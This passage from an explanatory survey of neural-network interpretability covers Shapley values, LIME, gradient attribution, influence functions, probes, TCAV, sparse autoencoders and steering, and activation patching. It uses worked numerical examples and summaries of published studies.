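Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions. The scores must add up to the total, interchangeable features must score the same, a feature that never changes the output must score zero, and the scores for a sum of two functions must be the sums of their separate scores. Lundberg and Lee popularized the idea in 2017 with SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. They estimate the values because the exact calculation runs through all 2ᵈ subsets of d features, which is about a million subsets for 20 features and roughly 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a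 handwritten digit. Decision trees are an exception, since the TreeSHAP algorithm uses their structure to compute exact values quickly.

The four conditions leave v(S) open, and so do not settle what "missing" means. Sarpong and Commey describe three common choices:

- The single-reference version gives absent features fixed baseline values, as in the journey example.
- The interventional version fills them in with values from other cases in the data and averages the outputs.
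- The conditional version does the same but uses only values that are likely given the features still present.

The interventional and conditional versions agree when the features are independent, which they rarely are. Take the bank whose network used an applicant's postcode but not their income. Suppose it approves everyone in rich postcodes and nobody elsewhere, half of all applicants live in rich postcodes, and income always matches postcode. A rich applicant's probability of approval is then 0.5 above the average. The interventional version gives the whole 0.5 to postcode. The conditional version gives 0.25 to postcode and 0.25 to income, because knowing someone's income is enough to predict the decision.

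Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which version is better. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional one for almost every purpose, arguing that the conditional one treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional version runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a high earner in an area with no high earners, where its outputs may mean little. The interventional version seems clearly better for finding out what the bank's network uses, provided the network behaves sensibly on such applicants.

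### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, fits a small surrogate model around one input. The software divides the input into pieces, such as the words of a sentence or regions of an image, and makes many copies with different pieces missing. It runs the network on each copy and fits a linear model g to the outputs by minimising

Σ π(z) (f(x_z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is a list of ones and zeros that records which pieces are present, x_z is the corresponding copy, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which usually limits the explanation to a few pieces. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

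The journey has only two pieces, so there are four possible copies, with outputs of 46, 30, 20 and 10. If all four have equal weight and there is no penalty, the best linear fit is 8.5 + 23A + 13B, which is off by 1.5 minutes in every case. The scores, 23 and 13, match the Shapley values. But LIME gives less weight to distant copies, and the dry journey on empty roads is the most distant. Cutting its weight to a tenth of the others' moves the scores to about 25.1 and 15.1. As its weight approaches zero, the scores approach 26 and 16, because a linear formula can match the other three outputs exactly. So by setting the width of the neighbourhood, the analyst also decides how much of the interaction is counted twice.

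KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, fits the same kind of linear model without the penalty and with different weights:

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|)]

where |z| is the number of features present and C(d, |z|) is the number of ways to choose them. The weight is infinite for the copy with everything present and the copy with nothing present, so the surrogate has to match the network exactly on both. That fixes the intercept at 10 and the sum of the scores at 36. The two remaining copies suggest scores of 20 and 10, and the best fit splits the missing 6 evenly, which again gives 23 and 13.

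The differences come down to the question that each score answers:

| Method | Question about the journey | Missing feature | Traffic | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the prediction change near this input? | None | 26 | 16 |
| Gradient × input | How much would each feature add if that slope held down to zero? | Zero | 26 | 16 |
| Occlusion | How many minutes would removing this feature alone save? | Replacement value | 26 | 16 |
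| Integrated Gradients | How do the 36 minutes build up along a straight path? | Baseline value | 23 | 13 |
| Shapley values | What does each feature add, averaged over all orders? | Baseline or values from the data | 23 | 13 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | Which linear formula fits all four cases best? | Replacement value | 23 | 13 |
| Linear fit, baseline weight 0.1 | Which linear formula fits best near this input? | Replacement value | 25.1 | 15.1 |

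A driver who is deciding whether to wait until after the rush hour should look at the 26, since the rain will still be falling. Someone who has to divide the blame for the 36 minutes needs scores that add up to 36. (Neither of them learns what they could change to arrive by a given time, which is a question for counterfactual explanations.)

### Attribution as small-scale distillation

LIME openly fits a simpler model to the network's outputs. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that seven other methods do so implicitly, including gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and KernelSHAP. They proved that each one amounts to finding

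g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

where the minimum is over linear models g, x₀ is the input to be explained, ξ is a random change to it, E is the average over those changes, and ℓ is a loss that measures how far g is from the network f. The methods differ in the changes they use, which define the neighbourhood, and in the loss.

| Method | Neighbourhood on which the linear model is fitted | What it has to match |
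|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The input plus vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus larger random noise | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | The input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| C-LIME | The input plus random noise | Outputs |
| LIME | Copies with features missing, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
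| KernelSHAP | Copies with features missing, Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Copies with one feature missing | Changes in output |

The proof for the gradient methods uses the fact that a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, its weights w. If the loss is the squared distance between the network's gradient and w, the best w is the average of the network's gradients over the neighbourhood. SmoothGrad computes this average over noisy copies of the input, and as the noise shrinks the average becomes the plain gradient. Averaging over scaled copies instead gives Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, where the factor of xᵢ comes from the chain rule.

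This makes attribution a small-scale form of distillation, with the network as the teacher, a linear model as the student and the neighbourhood as the training set. Han and colleagues note that researchers had already used the gradient-matching loss to distil one network into another. The comparison also suggests training the surrogate on realistic inputs and testing it on held-out ones. Craven and Shavlik generated cases that resembled the real data, whereas LIME's copies with missing pieces often do not. Han and colleagues add that, as far as they know, LIME software doesn't hold out any copies to test the fit, so the surrogate can overfit a small sample unnoticed.

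The surrogates are models, so one can check their predictions. The gradient at the rainy rush-hour journey corresponds to the formula 4 + 26A + 16B, which is accurate near that journey but predicts 4 minutes for a dry journey on empty roads, where the model gives 10. The Shapley values correspond to 10 + 23A + 13B, which is exact for both journeys but 3 minutes too high when there is only traffic or only rain. Any linear formula is off by at least 1.5 minutes in at least one of the four cases.

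Han and colleagues proved a general version of this, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Each type of surrogate has a smallest worst-case error that it can achieve over all inputs. However well a surrogate of that type fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least that large. So no explanation is best until someone specifies the neighbourhood. In a test on a network that predicted countries' life expectancy, the methods based on removing or scaling features were best at identifying unimportant features when the researchers set features to zero. Gradients and SmoothGrad were best when the researchers added noise instead.

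To help users choose a method, Han and colleagues propose that when the model is linear, the surrogate should recover the model's weights. With continuous data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this. The others return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, although a small change to the loss would fix this for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. The check is sensible for someone who wants to reconstruct the model, but a loan applicant who asks how much their income counted probably wants the weight times the income. The framework leaves out some popular methods, such as Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps from a late layer of an image network.

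An explanation that fits the network well near one input may still reveal little about how the network behaves elsewhere. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that users learn nothing from common local explanations beyond the prediction unless they can assume the model is fairly simple or stable.

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They minded when the methods gave different top features, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether a feature had raised or lowered the output, but not when only the scores differed, since they knew that the methods use different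 scales. One mentioned a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Their simplest measure is the share of top features that two explanations Eₐ and E_b have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of Eₐ ∩ top k of E_b| / k

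Stricter measures also require the features to have the same rank, the same sign or both. For methods that rely on random samples, the researchers used enough samples for the scores to stabilize, so sampling error is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

One of their datasets was COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a network trained on these data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. One would expect this pattern from the neighbourhoods. Of the 15 possible pairs of methods, 10 had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank high the features that the other ranked low. Feature agreement was somewhat better, but the researchers compared the top five features out of seven,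 and two random lists of five would share 71% of their entries on average.

Disagreement was worse on news articles, where every word is a feature. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of each image and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. Methods probably agree more easily when they have few features to rank.

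In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it, and gradient × input in 7.0% of those that included it. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. A match with intuition makes an explanation plausible, but it is poor evidence of faithfulness. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, 36% described no way of resolving them, and only 14% suggested measuring fidelity or something similar.

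*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the network so that explanation methods agree about it, with a setting that controls how much they agree. This may reduce confusion for users, but the explanations are no longer entirely post-hoc, because the network has been changed to suit them. Agreement also doesn't prove that the explanations are accurate, because two methods can make the same mistake.

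### What to report with an attribution

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if they share the same baseline, treatment of missing features, path and sampling scheme. Otherwise, it may reflect only the analyst's choices. They suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing baselines, and then estimating how much of the gap is approximation error. Analysts should report a real disagreement only if these match.

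They also propose ten things to report with every attribution:

1. the model and the exact output that the scores explain, such as a logit or a probability
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores before display
3. the baseline or reference data
4. how missing features are filled in
5. the path or sampling scheme
6. which mathematical properties the method has, such as completeness
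7. the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the likely error
8. the result of a check that the scores change when the network's weights are randomised or it is trained on shuffled labels
9. a measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known weaknesses that apply to the case

A report can be brief. In their example for an image classifier, the analyst states that the scores explain the logit of the predicted class, that the baseline is a blurred copy of the image, and that 200 steps along the path kept the integration error below 1%. The list is only a proposal. A user could learn from a complete report which question the scores answer, but would still need to work out which question to ask. Items 3 and 4 alone would clear up most of the confusion in the journey example.

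### Which training examples mattered?

If the journey model overestimates rainy trips, the cause may lie in its training data, which feature attribution does not examine. The obvious way to measure the effect of a training example is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the predictions. This is impractical for every sentence in a language model's training data, because each one would need its own training run. Influence functions estimate the change in predictions without retraining. They began in statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017.

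Suppose that training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Removing example z takes away its share of the loss, and the parameters shift by about (1/n)H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss on z. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves as each pair of parameters changes. Where the loss is steeply curved, the parameters move only a little. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss on a new case z′ then shows how the model's performance on that case would change. Leaving out the constant 1/n, the influence of z on z′ is

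I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive score means that the loss on z′ would rise if z were removed, so z was helpful.

Suppose a model has a single parameter and predicts that every journey will take the average time of 100 past journeys. That average is 30 minutes, and one of the journeys took 129. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for the long journey is 30 − 129 = −99. Under the formula, the estimated change in the prediction from removing that journey is −0.99 minutes, which gives 29.01. The actual average of the other 99 journeys is 29 minutes.

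The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but engineers usually stop training before that. The Hessian also has one entry for each pair of parameters, which makes about 169 million entries for the digit network with 13,002 parameters and 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion. Computing H⁻¹ directly is therefore infeasible for a language model.

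*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three approximations. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and scores a training example by how similar its gradient is to the new case's gradient. TrackStar estimates the curvature from the correlations among compressed gradients. K-FAC, which should in theory be the most accurate, approximates each layer's Hessian as a product of two much smaller matrices. Even an exact calculation might not match the result of retraining, because training on the same data in a different random order also changes the network.

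Earlier results for language models were mixed. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, a 2023 study by Grosse and others found that influence scores mostly reflected the surface features of a text rather than its meaning. In 2025, Chang and others found that TrackStar was worse than BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, at finding the training text that stated a given fact. Ruis and others found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential ones in only 30–55% of cases.

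None of these studies could establish for certain where the model had learned the fact, so Sindlinger and colleagues controlled the training data. They trained one model with all the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact and one without them, and checked that only the first had learned it. They then tested whether influence functions could find those sentences. They used GPT-2-type models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. On average the top-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact, and the results varied with the method, the size of the model and what it had to learn.

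If a training sentence ranks as influential but lacks the grammatical pattern being tested, the ranking need not be a mistake, because models can learn grammar from indirect evidence. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this for 15 patterns, using pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. Whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence is a yes-or-no result with no useful gradient, so they used the smooth loss −log σ(m), where m is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. For each pattern, they retrained the model without the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5% of the training text.

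Removing the sentences chosen by influence lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every pattern and all five starting models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The chosen sentences were specific to their pattern, because removing those chosen for a different pattern lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points. Removing sentences chosen for sharing words with the test pairs had less effect than removing those chosen by influence, so the influence scores reflected more than vocabulary.

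This result, which comes from actual retraining, is good evidence that influence functions can find training data that matters. However, it applies to large groups of sentences, not single examples. The models had only about 67 million parameters, and the largest losses were generally on patterns they had not learned well in the first place. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that in large language models, influence scores can correspond only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data.

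Different data attribution methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claims. For example, if payments to authors depended on the scores, a use that Sindlinger and colleagues mention, a company that wanted to pay less could report scores from the method that gave an author's work the lowest influence.

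## What concepts does a network represent?

Attribution methods score pixels, words or training examples, but people usually explain a decision with concepts, such as stripes on an animal or sarcasm in a review. To find out whether a network represents a concept, researchers examine its activations. They can train a classifier to detect a concept they already have in mind from them, or train a second network to break the activations into features and then work out what each feature represents.

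### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model registers that a text is about basketball. The researcher runs the model on texts about basketball and on other texts, records the activations h at one layer, and fits weights w and a bias b so that

p = σ(w·h + b)

is close to 1 for the basketball texts and close to 0 for the rest. The language model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new texts, often with a measure called AUC. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random basketball text than to a random text on another subject, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

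A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. For example, the bank's network decided loans by postcode and ignored income, but a probe could still read income from its activations fairly accurately, because they carry the postcode and richer people live in certain postcodes.

A probe can also succeed by memorising. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, in which every word gets an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be 3 and "run" always 7. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy but also learns the arbitrary labels with 92% accuracy, most of its success may come from its capacity to memorise.

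Researchers have to intervene on the network to learn whether it uses the information a probe finds, because control tasks don't show this. Elazar and others introduced one such intervention, amnesic probing, in 2021. They deleted the directions from which a linear probe can read a property and checked whether the model's predictions changed. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much the model depended on that property.

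Researchers can also steer the model, which means pushing its activations along the probe's direction, and see whether the concept appears in the output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this for 500 concepts on two sizes of Gemma 2, a language model from Google. The probes detected concepts with an average AUC of 0.940 but scored only 0.098 out of 2 for steering. The model may still use these concepts, because the best direction for telling texts apart may not be the best one for changing the output. A simpler direction, the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it, detected concepts equally well and scored 0.239 for steering.

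### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, combined a probe with a gradient. Their method, TCAV, starts with examples of a concept, such as photos of striped objects, and a set of random photos. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped photos. TCAV then measures how the logit for a class, such as "zebra", changes as the activations move along v:

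S(x) = ∇h(a)·v

Here a is the list of activations for image x, and h is the function that the rest of the network applies to a to compute the logit. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive.

Suppose the layer has two neurons. The striped photos have average activations of (5, 4) and the random photos (1, 1). If both groups spread out equally in all directions, v points from one average to the other. That direction is (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) after scaling to length 1. Suppose also that the zebra logit is h = a₁a₂ − 2a₁. Its gradient is (a₂ − 2, a₁), which gives these results for four zebra photos:

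| Activations | Gradient | S |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |
| (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 0.4 |
| (1, 3) | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| (3, 2) | (0, 3) | 1.8 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score would be the same if the first value were −20, because only the signs count. At a layer where the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, the gradient is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

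Any set of photos, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photos, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this check removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

In two widely used image classifiers, TCAV found that stripes mattered for "zebra" and red for "fire engine", but also that the concept "female" mattered for "apron". To test the method against a known answer, the researchers trained four networks on photos with captions of varying reliability, then removed the captions to see which networks still worked. The TCAV scores closely matched what each network relied on. When 50 people tried to tell from heat maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

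The researchers also examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2 had a fairly high score for grade 1, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted wanted to make the network give the aneurysms less weight.

TCAV can show that a concept is related to a prediction, but not that the tested concepts account for all of it. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a completeness score for this:

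completeness = (accuracy from concept scores alone − chance) / (network's accuracy − chance)

If chance is 50%, the network reaches 90% and the best classifier that sees only the concept scores reaches 80%, completeness is 0.75. A set of concepts can lack only one and still score zero. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs whether an odd number of its inputs are on, where each input is on half the time. A classifier that sees all the inputs but one can do no better than chance.

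### Why single neurons are hard to read

TCAV tests only the concepts an analyst thinks of. To discover others, an analyst might look at which inputs activate each neuron. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a well-known image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose features A, B and C share two neurons, and their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). Measuring along B's direction gives −0.5, and a network that treats negative values as zero correctly reads B as absent. If A and B are both present, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, and if all three are present, they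 cancel out. So the arrangement works well only for features that rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to interpret, since the first responds to all three features.

However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) fit into two neurons without interfering, yet both neurons respond to both features. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three alternatives to superposition. The other two are features that do not correspond to directions, and representations that combine parts without having separate features.

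### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activations x into feature strengths z, and a decoder turns these back into an approximation x̂ of the activations:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has its own direction, which is a column of W_dec, and there are usually many more features than neurons. Training minimises

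L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalises them.

Suppose the decoder has learned the directions of A, B and C, and the activations are (2, 0). Strengths of (2, 0, 0) reconstruct them exactly. So do strengths of (3, 1, 1), because B and C together contribute (−1, 0). Both have zero reconstruction error, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the first, which uses only one feature. The penalty also lowers A's strength slightly, because the loss is smallest at 1.95 instead of the true value of 2. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping only the K largest features, or by penalising the number of active features instead of their strength.

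In practice the dictionaries are very large. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used autoencoders with about 131,000 features on layers of Gemma 2 that have 3,584 activations. Around 10 of the features are active at a time. They caution that such a dictionary may be incomplete, and cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

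### Labelling features and testing them by steering

The features come without names, and there are too many for people to label. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe the usual solution in *Position*. A language model reads some texts that activate a feature strongly and some that don't, and proposes a concept that only the first group shares. To check the label, a language model marks which texts in a set contain the concept, and researchers compare the marks with the feature's values. Labels for features of large language models include "Byzantine Empire", "two-digit numbers in the 10–20 range" and "dangers of bleach and ammonia".

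The labels can be wrong or too broad. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" that picked out things connected with Italy, with an AUC of 0.989. Another feature, for mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase for "living room". The "Byzantine Empire" feature, however, also responds to French and Spanish texts.

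Steering tests whether a feature affects the output in the way that its label suggests. The researcher fixes the strength of feature f at a chosen value α and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so the new activations are

x + (α − z_f)d_f

where z_f is the feature's original strength and d_f is its direction. In a well-known demonstration from 2024, Anthropic raised the strength of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature and produced a chatbot that brought the bridge into every response.

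### Comparisons with simpler methods

In early 2025, two large comparisons found that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler methods. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues gave the supervised methods 144 training examples per concept. For steering, another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

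| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that best fits the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

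Bad labels seem to explain most of the poor detection, since choosing features by their fit to the examples raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, however. The detection test may also have been rather easy, since word counts did well on it.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that used a sparse autoencoder's features with probes that used the activations directly, on 113 datasets with tasks such as recognising basketball players' names or front-page headlines. They tested whether adding autoencoder probes would help someone who already had five standard methods and used validation data to pick the best one for each task. The autoencoder probe was picked for 14 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. Adding it also brought no overall gain when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. When some training labels were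 wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts, autoencoder probes did worse on average than ordinary ones.

An earlier study had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues suspected came from a weak baseline. In their tests, autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token of a text. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use every token, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also had a good way to do so. According to Peng and colleagues, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave autoencoder research a lower priority in response to the two comparisons.

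Defenders of sparse autoencoders replied that the comparisons had used the wrong features for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished features that respond to a pattern in the input from features that have an understandable effect on the output, and found that few do both. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times better. An improvement of that size would raise the average *AxBench* score to between 0.33 and 0.50, still well below the score for prompting. Feature choice remains a problem, since *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best ones to steer with. A concept may be split between several features, and those that point in nearly the same direction as a probe tend to steer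 about equally well.

Jørgensen and Hansen blamed the labels. They matched features to the tags that users put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches in each forum. Steering with these features came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA in several forums, though it remained behind prompting. The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, because the LoRA score comes from a different and probably harder set of concepts. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels, but steering nearly caught up with it on the rating for including the concept, so better labels probably helped. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

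### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, and that the negative results about them all concern tasks in which the researcher names a concept in advance. Autoencoders have little to offer in those tasks because their reconstructions contain less information than the original activations, which puts their probes at a disadvantage, and because developers have already trained language models to follow prompts. (Concept bottleneck models also need their concepts in advance.) When the concepts weren't known, researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find which ones predict clicks on news headlines or the party of a speaker in Congress, and which ones a language model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem.

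This argument is strongest for questions about data. If a feature leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researcher can check by counting the headlines, even if the autoencoder is unreliable. A claim about what a language model computes is harder to check and needs an intervention. When researchers trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, the usual summary scores often failed to distinguish the results from those for trained models.

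Simpler methods can sometimes lead to the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues used one autoencoder feature to find that many sentences in a standard grammar dataset were mislabelled, and another to find that the AI-written texts in a second dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. They then reached both conclusions with ordinary probes. They accept that an autoencoder has one advantage, because a probe finds a single direction for each task while an autoencoder can split it into many separate features.

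The neurons themselves may also be a better starting point than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, describe its computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They used these neurons to trace steps in the computation. But developers still make autoencoders for new models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lists sets of autoencoders for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and a set that Alibaba produced for its own Qwen models.

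### Extracting concepts that preserve the prediction

The autoencoder loss above measures how accurately the activations are reconstructed, but a small error in the activations can greatly change the network's prediction. Methods that extract concepts from image classifiers have the same weakness. Many of them collect the activations for images of one class in a matrix A and approximate A as UWᵀ, where U and W have no negative entries. Each column of W is a concept, and U records how much of each concept an image contains.

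Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, added a term that penalises changes in the prediction:

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

Here h is the rest of the network, including the softmax, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. To show why keeping these probabilities close matters, the researchers took images that a network classified correctly and replaced the activations with their reconstructions. The network still recognised all the images of trains with FACE, but only 40% of them with an earlier method, CRAFT.

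They then ran two tests of faithfulness. The deletion test removes concepts from the activations, starting with the most important, and records how quickly accuracy falls. The insertion test starts from blank activations and adds the concepts back in the same order. Both scores are higher if the concepts ranked first matter most to the network. For a network trained on ImageNet photos, the results were:

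| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Reconstruction error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.484 | 0.908 | 0.296 | 0.359 |
| CRAFT | 0.752 | 0.932 | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| FACE | 0.891 | 0.969 | 0.497 | 0.220 |

FACE had the worst reconstruction error but the best score on both the insertion and deletion tests. The deletion result is more impressive because FACE trains its concepts to reproduce the network's predictions, so the network would be expected to do well once the insertion test restores them all.

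Bhusal and colleagues also prove that the total change in the predicted probabilities is at most √(2·KL). This guarantee is fairly weak, because for a KL divergence of 0.220 the limit is 0.66, and one class's probability could change by up to 0.33.

More faithful concepts may be less intuitive. For photos of people with grey hair, CRAFT highlighted the hair, while FACE indicated that the network relied on facial features. An engineer who trusted the CRAFT explanation could miss that the network might misclassify a young person with grey hair. Bhusal and colleagues have not tested whether people understand FACE's concepts, and the method does not yet work on transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

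## What steps inside the network lead to its answer?

Probes and sparse autoencoders can reveal that a language model represents Texas while it processes a question about Dallas, and steering can test whether that representation affects the output. These methods don't show how the model gets from the question to the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe that computation as a series of steps people can follow, much as an engineer might reverse-engineer a program without its source code.

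### Is this work post-hoc?

Mechanistic interpretability is post-hoc in that researchers do it after training, but it aims to trace the mechanism behind a decision, which Lipton classed as transparency.

The difference matters mainly for testing. A decision tree fitted to the bank's network predicts only the network's outputs, while a claim that certain neurons carry the applicant's postcode also predicts what will happen if those neurons are changed, which researchers can test. The claim can still be wrong, and even a correct one doesn't make the network intrinsically interpretable. Some of the most detailed mechanistic work also uses a stand-in for the network, which brings back the problems of surrogate models.

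### Activation patching

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Each attention layer contains several heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers process each token separately, using ordinary neurons. The model computes the logits for the next token from the residual stream at the final token.

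Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another and measures how much the answer changes. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, demonstrates it on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. Both prompts begin "After John and Mary went to the store". The clean prompt continues "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "John". The corrupted prompt replaces "Mary gave" with "John gave", so the next word should be "Mary". The tutorial measures the answer as the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary".

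1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations. Here m is 4.276, which makes "John" about 72 times as probable as "Mary".
2. Run the corrupted prompt. Now m is −2.738, and "Mary" is about 15 times as probable as "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the residual stream at one layer and one token with its saved clean value. The later layers then run as usual.

The effect of the patch is

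score = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

A patch that changes nothing scores 0 and one that fully restores the clean answer scores 1. The denominator is 7.014, so a patch that raises m to 0.769 scores 0.5.

Covering every layer and token takes about 200 runs. In the early layers, only the second mention of a name matters, because the prompts differ only there. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the final token, where the model uses it to predict the name. Patching shows where the information is at each stage, but not what each head does.

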